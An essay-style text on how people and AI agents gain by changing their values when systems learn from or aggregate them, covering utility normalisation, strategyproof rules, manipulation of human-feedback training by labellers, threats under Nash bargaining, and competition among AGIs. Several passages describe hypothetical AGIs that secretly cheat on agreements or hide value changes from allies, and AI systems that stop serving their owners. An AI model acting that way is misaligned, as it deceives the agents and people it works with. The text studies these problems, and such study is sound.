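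Behaviour that people change because an AI is learning from them isn't always worse evidence of their values. A participant who refuses a $2 offer because an AI is learning may be showing how she wants it to treat people. If she accepts the same offer when no AI is learning, she shows what she herself will put up with. A system that makes offers to the public might do better to learn from her refusal, while one that manages her household budget might do better to learn from her acceptance.

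Asking for consent may change the data less than expected. In an experiment in *Opting In?*, most participants agreed to AI training, but most of those who agreed chose not to read how it would use their data. They behaved much like people who knew nothing about the training. Those who read the information refused unfair offers more often, though people who choose to read it may already differ from others. In a second experiment, people given brief or detailed notices spent similar amounts of time reading and changed their behaviour similarly. If few people read a notice, most of the data stays unchanged, but the consent of those who didn't read it means little, and the data comes from a mixture of informed and uninformed people.

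Another response is to tell people that the AI is learning from them and allow for how this changes their behavior. In *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms*, Cen, Ilyas and Mądry (2023) argue that developers are usually wrong to assume that people's reactions don't depend on the algorithm. A service could estimate Irene's tastes together with her beliefs about the algorithm and how long she expects to keep watching. If she expects to watch ten more videos and fears a flood of cat videos, the service shouldn't treat her skipping one as proof that she dislikes them. But the service would need evidence of her beliefs besides her behavior, because Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that behavior alone cannot separate a person's goals from her way of pursuing them.

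A service could give different people different descriptions of its algorithm, as in the music experiment, and compare their behaviour. To do this honestly, it would have to run algorithms that really differed. It could still go wrong by assuming people are more calculating than they are. In the 2025 ultimatum game, the service would conclude that someone who refused $2 cared more about fairness than about the money and all the later gains, when they may simply have followed their first reaction.

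It may be easier to give people a better way to say what they want. In Shirali's model, even a slightly tiresome signal, such as an extra click that brings no direct benefit, greatly reduces how far ahead people must look to influence the service. Irene could watch one cat video and click to say she doesn't want more, though she would have to make that effort every time.

The service could also give people less reason to mislead it. A Caltech summary of a talk by Podimata lists three proposals from the work with Haupt and Hadfield-Menell. The service could rely partly on what it already knew about people's preferences, begin with moderately personalised content that people are likely to enjoy, or tell users that it won't base recommendations on things everybody likes. Under the last rule, the folk lover could play chart hits without the service mistaking her for an ordinary listener. But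 the service would learn less from her choices, and she would have to believe its promise.

Removing the personal benefit doesn't always help. People trained the AI to be fair even when only others would face it, and they kept refusing unfair offers after the training ended. A system that spends Ruth's money can't remove the benefit entirely, because what it learns about her has to affect what it does for her. At most, it can use rules under which she gains nothing from false information.

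A cleverer agent might remove Nora's reason to lie. If it could predict how Walter's agent would respond, she could truthfully declare a cost of 1/2, and it would choose on its own to bring 1/4. It would also refuse the contract at 0.45. But if Walter's agent followed the same plan, both would bring 1/4, the price would fall to 1/2, and neither owner would earn anything.

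## Combining people's values without rewarding those who change theirs

When one AI system serves several people, it has to combine what they want, and its method determines whether any of them would gain by wanting something else. Suppose that Irene, the number theorist, and her brother Tom inherit a lake house and ask an AI system to decide whether to make it a retreat for mathematicians, make it a boatbuilding school, or sell it. Irene has kept some of her fondness for boats, so she likes the retreat best and the school fairly well. Tom likes the school best, and neither of them wants to sell.

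### Putting two people on one scale

The system could add up their utility functions and choose the plan with the highest total, but the result would depend on the scale of each function, which is arbitrary. Suppose Irene rates the retreat at 1, the school at 0.6 and a sale at 0. This means only that she would be equally content with the school for certain or a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of the retreat and a 40 per cent chance of a sale. Ratings of 10, 6 and 0 describe the same preferences. If Tom rates the retreat at 0.5, the school at 1 and a sale at 0, the school wins by 1.6 to 1.5 with Irene's first set of ratings, and the retreat wins by 10.5 to 7 with her second, although neither of them wants anything different.

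The system can't avoid the problem by combining people's values in some way other than adding them. Harsanyi proved in 1955 that if a group chooses as consistently as a rational person would, and favours whatever all its members favour, it must act as if maximising a weighted sum of their utility functions. His theorem doesn't specify the weights. Choosing them requires normalisation, which means rescaling people's utility functions so that we can add them together.

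The simplest way is to give everyone's worst option 0 and everyone's best option 1:

| | Retreat | School | Sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irene | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Tom | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 1.5 | 1.6 | 0 |

The school wins. Now suppose Irene loses her remaining interest in boats and comes to see the school as no better than a sale. Her ratings become 1, 0 and 0, and the retreat wins by 1.5 to 1.0. She originally rated the retreat at 1 and the school at 0.6, so the change was worth making by her original values. A much smaller change would have been enough, since the retreat wins if she rates the school below 0.5.

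If the system relied on what Irene told it, she could get the same result by lying. If it read her values directly from her brain, she couldn't lie, but she would still gain by actually losing interest in boats. Better methods of finding out what people want therefore make changing more attractive than pretending, but don't remove the incentive to change.

In large groups, this scale encourages people to rate everything at either 0 or 1. *Preference intensity representation* gives a condition under which two voting rules are equivalent in large elections if people vote strategically. Rating options from 0 to 1 and approving or disapproving of each one meet that condition. People who could choose their own values would then have reason to love everything they can accept and detest the rest. Some political outrage may arise this way, though there are many other explanations.

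Tom can respond by coming to care only about the school. The retreat and the school then tie at 1 each, and the system has to toss a coin. By their original values, Irene now expects 0.8 and Tom 0.75, a total of 1.55 instead of 1.6. The loss is small, but it could grow. Suppose a neighbour suggests mathematics in winter and boats in summer, which Irene and Tom would both once have rated at 0.9. Now that they care only about their first choices, they will turn it down.

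Becoming kinder can leave a person worse off. Suppose Irene had originally rated the school at only 0.4, so the retreat would have won by 1.5 to 1.4. She then comes to care about Tom's wishes as much as her own, and averages his ratings with hers. After rescaling, she rates the retreat at 1 and the school at 0.93, and the school wins by 1.93 to 1.5. She still slightly prefers the retreat, but the system has counted Tom's wishes twice, once in his ratings and once in hers. It could count only what each of them wants for themselves, but that would leave out something Irene sincerely cares about. Leaving it out seems reasonable if she would otherwise have a reason to stay selfish, and less reasonable if she isn't thinking about that and just wants her brother to be happy.

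### Giving everyone an equal say

The 0-to-1 scale gives more influence to some kinds of people than others. Suppose there are a hundred plans. One person rates half of them at 1 and half at 0. Another rates one plan at 1, one at 0 and the other 98 at 0.5. In most decisions between two plans, the second person will have no influence, while the first will often have as much as anybody can.

In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, the philosophers Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord object to the scale for this reason, though they mostly discuss moral theories rather than people. Their example is a woman who is 99 per cent sure of a theory that values happy lives, up to a limit of ten billion, and 1 per cent sure of one that absolutely forbids lying. On a 0-to-1 scale, a single lie is as bad as ten billion lives of agony, so she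 mustn't lie to a murderer at her door to save her family.

They argue for scaling by variance, a measure of how widely a person's ratings spread around their average. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, and so:

scaled rating = (rating − average of the person's ratings) ÷ (standard deviation of the person's ratings)

Everyone's scaled ratings then have a variance of 1. In the example with a hundred plans, this scaling increases the ratings of the person with 98 middling plans about sevenfold relative to the other person's.

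One of their arguments is geometric. Someone who rates every option the same has no influence. If we plot a person's ratings as a point, with one coordinate for each option, we can measure her influence by the distance from that point to the nearest point where all the ratings are equal. If we use ordinary straight-line distance, people have equal influence when their ratings have the same standard deviation. Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors accept that other ways of measuring distance support other scales, including the one from 0 to 1.

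Their other argument for scaling by variance assumes we don't know what everyone else wants. If we add a very small amount of weight to one person's ratings, she can expect the chosen option to be better by her own ratings. Scaling by variance makes this expected improvement equal for everyone.

Similar reasoning shows why people who know nothing about others' preferences have no reason to change their own. The chance that Irene tips a large group from one option to another is roughly proportional to the gap between them in the ratings the system uses. What she gains by it is the gap in her original ratings. So, adding over all pairs of options:

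expected gain is proportional to the sum of (gap the system uses) × (gap in her original ratings)

The results for three sets of values are below. Only comparisons within a column mean anything.

| Irene's values after any change | 0-to-1 scale | Scaled by variance |
|---|---|---|
| Retreat 1, school 0.6, sale 0 (no change) | 1.52 | 3.70 |
| Retreat 1, school 1, sale 0 | 1.60 | 3.39 |
| Retreat 1, school 0, sale 0 | 1.40 | 2.97 |

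On the 0-to-1 scale, Irene would do best to start loving the school as much as the retreat. If the system scales by variance instead, she would do best to stay as she is, whatever her original ratings are. Scaling by variance limits the overall size of the gaps, and under that limit the sum is largest when the gaps the system uses are proportional to her original ones.

The political scientist Samuel Merrill had proposed the same scaling for elections, calling it standard-score voting. According to an extract in Accurate Democracy's *Different uses for voting*, the method doesn't reduce to approving or disapproving of each option, and under uncertainty a voter's best ballot closely reflects what she really wants.

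### When Irene knows what Tom wants

But Irene has known her brother all her life. Scaled by variance, the ratings are:

| | Retreat | School | Sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irene before the change | 1.14 | 0.16 | −1.30 |
| Irene after the change | 1.41 | −0.71 | −0.71 |
| Tom | 0 | 1.22 | −1.22 |
| Total before | 1.14 | 1.39 | −2.52 |
| Total after | 1.41 | 0.52 | −1.93 |

The school wins before the change and the retreat wins after it, just as on the 0-to-1 scale. Irene's rating of the school again has to fall below 0.5 for the retreat to win. At exactly 0.5, her ratings and Tom's are mirror images, so any scale that treats the two of them alike gives a tie.

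Scaling by variance also creates its own incentive for people to change their values. Irene can widen the gap between her scaled ratings of the retreat and the school by coming to half like the idea of a sale. With ratings of 1, 0 and 0.5, that gap rises from 2.12 to 2.45. If there were ten plans and everyone knew which two were in the lead, she would do best to come to love one of the two, hate the other and have the same middling opinion of the remaining eight. Her ratings would then provide no information about how those eight compare. On the 0-to-1 scale, her opinions of the other plans don't reduce her influence over the choice between the leaders, so she can keep them. Scaling by variance is better when people can't guess the result, but the cruder 0-to-1 scale may do less harm when they can.

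### What a safe rule has to give up

A better scale would not solve the problem. A rule for choosing one outcome from people's reported preferences is strategyproof if nobody can ever gain by misreporting their own. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, if people may have any preferences and at least three outcomes can win, the only strategyproof rules are dictatorships, where one fixed person always gets her first choice. Adding up scaled ratings is not a dictatorship, so somebody can gain by a false report in some situations, including Irene and Tom's.

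A partial solution is for the system to pick Irene or Tom at random and do what that person likes best. Neither then has any reason to lie, but they expect only 0.8 and 0.75, the same as when both went to extremes.

Another solution works when each person has an ideal amount and prefers amounts closer to it. Suppose five cousins must decide how much to spend on repairing a roof, and their ideal amounts are $10,000, $20,000, $30,000, $60,000 and $90,000. If the system takes the average, they spend $42,000, and the cousin who wants $60,000 can get it by claiming to want $150,000. If it takes the median, the middle value, they spend $30,000. The same cousin can't raise this by asking for more, and asking for less than $30,000 would only lower it.

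People can also pay for their influence. Under the Clarke tax, anyone whose report changes the result pays what the change costs everyone else. Suppose one point on the 0-to-1 scale is worth $10,000 to both Irene and Tom. If Irene changes the result from the school to the retreat, Tom loses half a point, so she pays $5,000. By her original values, the retreat is worth only $4,000 more than the school, so she is better off keeping the school. But the tax gives richer people more say, because they will pay more to get what they want. Merrill noted that correcting for this requires weighting people's votes, which standard-score voting avoids.

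### Lying and changing lead to the same outcome

These rules are meant to stop people from lying, but they also stop people from gaining by a real change of values. To see why, let f be a rule that chooses an outcome using only what people report. Let u be Irene's original utility function, v another she might adopt, and r the reports of everyone else.

If she keeps u but falsely reports v, the outcome is f(v, r).

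If she adopts v and reports it truthfully, the outcome is also f(v, r).

Since the outcome is the same, her original values rate it the same. Now suppose that the rule is strategyproof. Then for every u, v and r:

u(f(u, r)) ≥ u(f(v, r))

The left side is what she gets, judged by her original values, if she keeps them and tells the truth. The right side is what she gets whether she lies or changes her values, so she gains from neither.

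The argument also works in reverse. Wherever a person could gain by reporting false values, they could also gain by actually adopting those values. A machine that read everyone's mind perfectly would still need a rule for turning their values into an outcome. If at least three outcomes could win and the rule was neither random nor a dictatorship, some people in some situations would gain by changing their values.

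If lies go unnoticed, however, Irene would rather lie, because she can keep her fondness for boats for the rest of her life instead of giving it up for one decision. People are tempted to change their values when the system is good at finding out what they really want.

### What a strategyproof rule cannot prevent

The argument covers only what a person gains through the rule. Ruth won friends by coming to care about the miners, and no rule for spending her inheritance could have made her classmates like her less for caring. If Irene lost interest in boats because her colleagues found them vulgar, a strategyproof rule would still act on her new values.

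The argument also depends on other people's reports staying fixed. Suppose the system picks one of the siblings at random, and Tom is fond of his sister Irene. When he sees that only the retreat will make her happy, he comes to want it too. The retreat is now certain, and by her original values Irene gets 1 instead of 0.8. She gains because Tom can see what she wants, much as Nora gained when Walter saw how she loved selling water.

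Some rules keep people honest by catching liars. Suppose the system adds up ratings from 0 to 1 but ignores anyone who fails a perfect lie detector. Irene has no reason to lie, because her ratings would be ignored. But if she really stops caring about boats, she passes the lie detector and gets the retreat. The proof doesn't apply here because the outcome depends on both what she reports and whether it is true. Such a system could look safe in every test with liars and still reward people who can change their values.

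### Learning from many people's judgements

Developers commonly train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people called labellers compare pairs of answers and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. Since people adjust their choices when they know an AI is learning from them, labellers who disagree may try to pull the model their way. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) worked out how much damage this could do and what would have to be given up to prevent it.

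In their model, every answer has known features, such as how detailed or how funny it is. A labeller gives each feature a weight, and her rating of an answer is the sum of each feature's amount times its weight. Her comparisons are slightly random in the same way as Nora's choices among the carts, so she usually picks the answer she rates higher.

A strategic labeller picks false weights and makes all her comparisons as if those weights were her own. A labeller who had really adopted them would make the same choices with the same probabilities, so the results apply to her as well.

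In one of their examples, with features added here for illustration, one labeller cares only about detail and the other only about humour. The model can give an answer with 1/2 of each, or one with 3/4 of detail and no humour. Honest ratings add up to 1 for the balanced answer and 3/4 for the humourless one. If the labeller who likes detail rates answers as though she dislikes humour as much as she likes detail, the total for the balanced answer falls to 1/2 and the humourless one wins. She gets 3/4 instead of 1/2 by opposing what the other labeller wants, without exaggerating her love of detail.

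A single strategic labeller can cause much more harm than this. Suppose a hundred honest labellers would each get a benefit of almost 1 from a certain answer, and she would get nothing from it. An alternative would give her 0.01 and the others nothing, and it also has a lot of a feature that nobody cares about. If she acts as though she cares about that feature a hundred times as much as each of the others cares about anything, the alternative wins, and the total benefit falls from almost 100 to 0.01.

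This example depends on letting one person claim wishes as strong as everyone else's combined, so normalising the labellers' weights would prevent it. The smaller manipulation with detail and humour would still work, because the humourless answer wins by 0.53 to 0.50 even when both labellers' weight vectors have the same length.

Suppose the labeller in the hundredfold case isn't lying, and really has come to care that much about a feature nobody used to want. The alternative now gives her almost 100, and a system that goes by people's present values will record no loss. The other hundred labellers still get nothing, and by her old values she would have got 0.01.

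Kleine Buening and colleagues use the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem and its extension to random rules to prove that with k labellers, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/k of the best achievable total. Preventing all manipulation can therefore sacrifice much of the possible benefit. For example, a hundred mathematicians might each want a grant for their own field and care almost nothing for the others, but be nearly as happy with a shared library. A system that picks one of them at random and does what that person likes best will please only that person, when the library would have pleased everyone. But a rule designed to find such compromises would give people a reason to understate how much they like them.

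This is a worst case, and Kleine Buening and colleagues also offer a method that does better under stricter assumptions. It works like this:

1. For each labeller, estimate the weights that best explain her comparisons, and find the range of weights that could plausibly have produced them.
2. For each feature, take the median weight across labellers. Do this for every plausible combination of weights.
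3. Score each way the AI could behave by the least favourable of these medians.
4. Choose the behaviour with the highest score.

The main assumption is that the AI can vary every feature independently, so any mixture of detail and humour is possible. The AI then makes each feature as strong as it can if the median weight is positive, and as weak as it can if the median is negative. This amounts to a separate majority vote on each feature. Suppose five labellers give humour weights of −3, −1, 1, 2 and 2. The median is 1, so the AI tells jokes. If the labeller at −3 falsely reports −100, the average falls from 0.2 to −19.2, but the median stays at 1.

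If the system knew everyone's reported weights exactly, this method would be strategyproof and, by the argument about lying and changing, would give no labeller a reason to change her values either. But it has to estimate the weights, and a small error in one near zero can turn a like into a dislike. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with d features and n comparisons from each labeller, the limit on what anyone can gain by misreporting shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), so four times as many comparisons halve it. The comparisons also have to cover everything the AI might do, not only what it ought to do, because a lie could lead it to do any of those things.

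They also limit how far the result can fall short of the best possible average. Leaving out constants and the quality of the comparisons, the limit is:

√(d/k) + k × √(d/n)

Adding labellers reduces the first part and increases the second. If the number of labellers doubles, each must make four times as many comparisons to keep the second part steady.

The first part of the formula relies on the median of many labellers' weights being close to the average. The two are close when opinions spread about evenly on both sides, but not when a minority feels much more strongly than the majority. Suppose 60 per cent of labellers give jokes a weight of 1 and 40 per cent, perhaps people who ask about funerals, give them −10. The median is 1, so the AI will tell as many jokes as it can, even though the average is −3.4. Recruiting more labellers from the same population won't help. The method resists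 exaggeration by not counting how strongly people feel, so it leaves out sincere strong feelings too.

### Threats made while merging values

Instead of adding up utilities, the system could imitate a negotiation. The mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950 that bargainers should choose the outcome with the largest value of:

(Irene's gain over the fallback) × (Tom's gain over the fallback)

Nash's rule picks the outcome with the largest product of the siblings' gains over the fallback, which is what happens if they can't agree. It needs no normalisation, because multiplying all of Irene's ratings by ten multiplies every product by ten and leaves the order unchanged. If the fallback is a sale and the siblings can agree on a lottery, the rule gives a 25 per cent chance of the retreat and a 75 per cent chance of the school. This lottery is worth 0.7 by Irene's original values. If she has stopped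 caring about boats, the rule gives her the retreat for certain. So it also rewards her for changing her values, as bargaining over the hundred dollars rewarded the hard agents.

Nash's rule also rewards threats. Suppose Irene still has her original values but can burn down Tom's boatyard if they don't agree, at no loss to herself. On Tom's scale, where the school is 1 and a sale is 0, the fire would be −4. Any agreement is now a large gain for him compared with the fire, and the rule gives Irene the retreat for certain. She needs Tom to believe she would do it, so she has a reason to become vengeful. A system that combined people's values this way would give most to whoever was most willing to do harm.

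One proposal gives each person an AI with their utility function and lets these AIs negotiate under supervision. If they fail to agree, the system picks one of the AIs at random and lets it decide. This fallback is worth 0.8 to Irene and 0.75 to Tom. To make threats useless, each AI treats any outcome worse than the fallback as equal to it. Tom's AI then has no reason to accept the retreat to save the boatyard, because it rates both the retreat and the fire at 0.75.

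But an AI with those ratings would guard Tom's interests very badly, because it would prefer a 1 per cent chance of the school and a 99 per cent chance of the fire to the certainty of the retreat. It would also have to ignore harms that people threaten in order to get a better deal while still guarding against ordinary accidents, and telling these apart requires knowing why people do things. The proposal also doesn't stop people from exaggerating what they want. If Irene wanted to use the house for six weeks a year, she could come to want twelve and then give up six in return for something else.

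Adding up normalised ratings involves no fallback, so threatening to burn the boatyard gains nothing. But Tom can gain a similar advantage by adding a plan to the list. Consider the earlier case where Irene rated the school at 0.4 and the retreat would have won by 1.5 to 1.4. Tom now proposes a nightclub, which nobody wants. He likes it no better than a sale, and Irene dreads it. Suppose that for her it is as far below a sale as a sale is below the retreat. With the nightclub at 0, her ratings of the retreat, the school and a sale become 1, 0.7 and 0.5, and the school wins by 1.7 to 1.5.

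The system can prevent this by fixing each person's scale in advance, over all the decisions it expects to face, instead of rescaling for each new list. Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors prefer this approach for other reasons. They prove that rescaling for each list can lead to choosing B over A, C over B and then A over C. They admit that a fixed scale is much harder to use, because the system has to know how strongly Irene feels about a lake house compared with everything else it might decide for her.

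## When to read values that competition keeps changing

A system that fixes Irene's scale in advance has to read her values on a particular date, and the answer may depend on the date it picks. *Choosing for changing selves i*, a post on a Cardiff University blog, describes an everyday version of this problem. Someone deciding whether to adopt a child or emigrate would normally go by what she values. But her values may change, and then it is unclear which ones she should go by.

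Rivals and allies reward some values more than others, so the later we read people's values, the more of the rewarded ones we will tend to find. The size of this shift depends on what happens to people who refuse to change.

### When falling behind is fatal

Miller and colleagues considered the harshest case. Many AGIs share a territory, and each day they are paired at random to play a game in which both players gain by cooperating but each is tempted to cheat. They can rely on each other only if each sees that the other's values include an intention to cooperate with anyone who has the same intention.

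Let p be the share of an agent's values that it devotes to influencing others, for instance by caring about not betraying its allies. The remaining share, 1 − p, goes to everything else it wants, such as paperclips. An agent with a higher p gets more resources. For example, if loyalty to friends makes up 50 per cent of what Bill cares about and 51 per cent of what Cindy cares about, everyone would rather have Cindy as an ally, other things being equal.

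If many of the agents get barely enough to survive, Bill and Cindy each have to overtake the other, and p approaches 1. One of the three authors gives his students a similar problem, in which Lord Voldemort destroys a starving city's last food and offers to free 70 per cent of the people from the need to eat, choosing those who injure themselves most. Anyone who holds back may end up in the other 30 per cent, so nearly everyone either accepts death or injures themselves until they are barely alive.

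Some invented figures show what the agents lose. Suppose each agent spends its resources in proportion to its values, and gets:

resources = 25 + 30 × (its own p − the average p)

amount spent on its other goals = (1 − p) × resources

If nobody dies from falling behind, each agent stops at p = 1/6, because going further would take more from its other goals than the extra resources would add. Each agent then spends about 20.8 units on those goals. If the agents with the fewest resources die each day, stopping at 1/6 risks death, so the average p keeps rising. When everyone reaches p = 0.99, each agent still gets only 25 units and spends 0.25 units on what it originally wanted.

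A value learner that read an agent's values at this stage would correctly find that the agent cares almost entirely about being a good ally. Only the remaining 1 per cent of its values would show whether the agent originally wanted paperclips or boats.

### What the result depends on

The model makes four assumptions, and p approaches 1 only if all of them hold.

| Assumption | What happens without it |
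|---|---|
| Many agents compete for limited resources that they need to survive | Agents with a few strong rivals change somewhat, and an agent with none has no reason to change |
| An agent slightly less competitive than its neighbours dies | Agents stop changing once further change would set their other goals back, as at p = 1/6 |
| All agents have the same technology | An agent with a lead can keep more of its goals until the others catch up |
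| The agents do not coordinate to reduce competition | They can agree on a limit to p and keep most of their goals |

Coordination would help the most. If the agents in the example agreed to keep p at 0.1, each would spend 22.5 on its other goals instead of 0.25. Nobody would lose resources, because only differences in p affect who gets them. But each would fear that the others were cheating, and Miller and colleagues are unsure whether the agents could solve this problem.

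An agent gains by changing its values only if others can see the change, so an agreement to limit such changes is harder to break secretly. The agent could still cheat by showing the change to only one neighbour. For example, a paperclip maximiser might promise everyone that paperclips will always make up at least half of what it cares about, then go below half to please one neighbour and hide this from the rest.

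Even under all four assumptions, the survivors may not end up with the same values. The best values near a black hole may differ from those in the empty space between galaxies, and a mixture of aggressive and passive agents can last, as the hard and ordinary bargainers did. If the survivors did become alike, any shared goals would make it easier to agree on a limit, which might ease the competition.

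Some of the original goals may also survive in other agents. When an agent that values paperclips forms an alliance with another by adopting part of each other's values, the first comes to care less about paperclips and the second comes to care more. In the short story that opens the paper, only one machine cares about paperclips and humanity at first, but nearly all the machines end up caring about both a little. Someone who read the values of such a group late would find traces of many members' goals but couldn't tell who first held them.

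### Two agreements that each looked worthwhile

A series of changes can go wrong even when competition is less extreme. The paperclip and thumbtack maximisers merged their values to form an alliance, then gave in when a powerful machine that hated paperclips threatened war. Suppose they expected these results, in billions:

| Outcome | Paperclips | Thumbtacks | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
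| No alliance | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Alliance, if no one threatens it | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Alliance, then war | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Alliance, then surrender | 0 | 40 | 20 |

At first the paperclip maximiser cares only about paperclips, so it joins the alliance to get 15 instead of 10. After that it judges outcomes by the average, so it surrenders to get 20 instead of 6. It ends up with no paperclips and a wish to destroy any that appear. A system that read its values at that point and served them faithfully would help it destroy paperclips.

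Miller and colleagues propose a safeguard, an aversion to any later change that the machine's original values would condemn. With this safeguard, the machine would choose war, which leaves 6 billion paperclips. An earlier version of the paper, *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, extends this to a longer series of changes. Each time the machine changes its values, it also protects the ones it is about to leave behind, so every new change has to be a gain according to all its past values.

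With this safeguard, the machine's concern for paperclips might shrink under competition but would probably never reach zero. The concern could still disappear for other reasons. For example, a machine built to maximise the number of souls in heaven might abandon that goal if it found out that heaven doesn't exist.

The safeguard can also make allies trust the machine less. The original paperclip maximiser wants a veto for paperclips but not one for thumbtacks, since that might someday block a change that would produce more paperclips. It may therefore limit its future self's ability to protect the new, mixed values. Suppose it does, and the powerful machine loves paperclips and hates thumbtacks. Surrender would then produce 40 billion paperclips and no thumbtacks. This passes the paperclip veto, and the average of 20 billion still beats 6 billion, so the machine surrenders and its ally gets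 nothing it originally wanted.

An ally that foresees this will ask for a thumbtack veto as well. With both vetoes, the two machines can't surrender to either kind of enemy. This may discourage threats, but if it doesn't, it will lead to war.

### Leaving the competition to machines

In *Decoupling Deliberation from Competition*, Christiano (2021) suggests a way for people to protect their values from such struggles. Competition, in his sense, includes making money, fighting wars and running advertisements. Deliberation includes working out what we want, learning about the world and settling disagreements. Competition pushes people to change in whatever ways help them win, and he wants them to have the time and safety to change in ways they choose.

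Nora and Walter, the rival water sellers, could try to pause their competition until they had decided what they wanted from life. But they would have to stop doing anything that might give one of them an advantage later, and Christiano thinks this is a lot to ask. Instead, each could hand their spring to an AI system that reliably does what its owner wants. The two systems would compete without limits. Once Nora knew what she wanted, she would tell her system how to use what it had earned.

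This would remove Nora's reason to change her own values for profit. Walter's side responds to whatever decides how much water she brings, so her system could love selling while she kept her old tastes, much as a factory owner can hire a manager who cares about sales. It would help Ruth less, because her classmates liked her for what she herself cared about and would hardly have befriended her for having a sympathetic agent.

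The plan also requires AI systems that stay loyal. If people can't build them, the most competitive choice may be a system that wants to win for its own sake, and that system may end up competing with its owner.

Even with loyal systems, Christiano doubts that people could separate the two activities completely. Nora and Walter learn from talking to each other, but every conversation also gives them a chance to manipulate each other. They could think separately for a long time, but they would lose what they would have learned from each other. They could also agree on rules against manipulation, but somebody would have to define manipulation.

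Waiting also changes the owners' bargaining power. Before they know whose spring will prosper, both would gladly promise that the winner will treat the loser well. Once Nora has won, she has much less reason to promise anything. So they may have to make some agreements early, even if they take decades to decide what they value.

### What competition may keep in order

Christiano admits that competition works as a sanity check and that he finds losing it scary. People who reason badly tend to lose influence to people who reason better. If people who reason badly had machines that protected their influence, they could spend vast resources on projects that nobody really likes.

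Wei Dai suspected in a comment that competition does much more than this. Our present standards of reasoning came from the European Enlightenment and spread largely by conquest, or because people adopted them to avoid conquest or to keep up with others' living standards. Dai thought standards might drift without that pressure. People use beliefs partly as signals, as they do clothes, so beliefs may change as randomly as fashions. New technology such as social media can also disrupt standards unintentionally.

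Dai thought that bad deliberation could easily lose more than half of the future's potential value. Christiano guessed that about 10 per cent would be lost to failures that the wisest people alive could avoid, and another 10 per cent to failures that are harder to avoid. He thought competition might halve the loss from the easier failures but do little about the rest. By his figures, removing competitive pressure would lose about 5 per cent of the potential value, which might be worth accepting to stop that pressure from shaping people's values.

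Neither Christiano nor Dai had much evidence. Christiano saw little sign that societies get permanently stuck with bad standards. Dai agreed that direct evidence was hard to find, but pointed to people he knew who had recently come to believe absurd things. Christiano worried more that people would use AI to make a bad view permanent, so he favoured restricting some binding commitments.

Another comment on the post raised a problem about motives. People think and argue partly to show intelligence or loyalty and to attract allies and mates. If machines took over the competition, it is unclear why people would keep deliberating, or how well they would do it. Or people might keep competing for status themselves, since Nora can't become admired by owning an admirable machine. Deliberation would then be another contest in which holding certain values helps people win friends.

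### Whether good values can compete

Suppose the protection fails or nobody tries it. Joe Carlsmith discusses whether good values would survive in his July 2025 talk *Can Goodness Compete?*. He distinguishes two problems. In one, everyone loses by competing, as in an arms race, and would welcome an agreement to stop. The race towards p = 1 is this kind of problem, and Carlsmith is optimistic that better technology will help agents coordinate.

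He worries more that some values may be at a disadvantage even when nobody is wasting anything by their own standards. The usual reply is what Christiano calls the strategy-stealing assumption, which holds that agents with good values can copy whatever others do to gain resources and then use those resources differently. A kind agent and a paperclip maximiser could expand in the same way and differ only in what they built at the end.

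In Carlsmith's counterexample, an agent with "locust-like" values wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. It might burn a galaxy to reach the next one 1 per cent sooner. A kind agent can't do the same without destroying what it wanted the galaxy for. It can't negotiate a slower pace either, because the locust-like agent enjoys the race. Other agents might have an advantage because they are willing to lie, or because they have no frail human beings to protect.

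Strategic self-modification is another exception. In the model of extreme competition, the winning strategy is to *have* certain values. An agent can copy everything Cindy does, but if others can see that it doesn't care about its friends, they will still choose Cindy. To copy her fully, it has to give up some of what it wanted the resources for.

One reader of the talk thought there was about an 80 per cent chance that defenders would have the advantage in space, so ignoring locusts would lose only about 20 per cent of the future's value. Carlsmith thinks a world of locusts might not be entirely bleak. They would have to be very intelligent, and if any sufficiently reflective mind is conscious, they would be conscious. But he concludes that the best futures would probably require people to prevent some kinds of competition, which is also dangerous.

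Millidge (2026), in *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values*, asks how human values might fare among many competing AIs. Millidge calls this picture "AI polytheism" and contrasts it with "AI monotheism", in which one system improves itself until it far surpasses all others. Competition could still shape values under a single dominant system, because the system's parts could compete with one another for influence.

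Competition may continue to shape values even after machines can copy themselves exactly. Machines will probably keep designing better successors, and checking that a successor has the same values takes effort. Suppose two families of machines start with equal resources, but one uses 5 per cent of its resources in every generation for these checks. If growth is proportional to what remains, after 50 generations that family will have about 8 per cent as much as the other.

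The careless family may want something quite different by then, in which case its founders have not really won, but this does not affect selection. There is also some pressure against carelessness, because a family that checks nothing may soon stop resembling itself at all. The most successful machines might therefore keep their values fairly stable, but not perfectly. That would be a problem for any plan in which an AI system competes for centuries and then hands everything over to people.

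### Early, late or after a protected pause

If a system could read everyone's values only once and did so early, it would find values that competition among machines had not yet altered, but many would be values people had hardly thought about. Few people today have settled opinions about editing their children's personalities or running copies of their own minds, so the system would be acting on first guesses. Reading early would also not avoid the effects of competition altogether, since Ruth and Irene had already changed in ways that won them approval.

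The best early date may be one that has already passed. If the system announces that it will read values next January, people have until then to adopt whatever values give them an advantage, as Irene did when she stopped caring about boats. They can't change what they wanted last January, but they can lie about it, so the system would need diaries and other records from the time.

If the system reads people's values later, they will have learned more and argued longer, but it will also pick up values that spread for other reasons. Suppose a hundred communities start with different values, and a century later the ten that grew fastest contain nearly everybody. The system would find wide agreement on the values of those ten. They may have grown because they were wise, or because they taught their children to have large families and distrust outsiders.

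A protected period of reflection would in theory avoid both problems by giving people time to think, under rules that kept out manipulation and rivalry. But somebody has to decide what counts as manipulation, who takes part and when the period ends, and those in charge could choose rules that favour their own views. Carlsmith compares the most extreme controls to Cronus, who ate his children so that they could not overthrow him. The people being protected would also gain by coming to want what their protectors liked, which would be strategic self-modification again.

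*Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. A system that reads a person's values early and never updates that reading risks preventing legitimate changes, while one that reads them late risks accepting illegitimate ones. The principle seems right, but a system can't apply it without a way to tell which changes are legitimate, and a change that won someone friends may be either kind.

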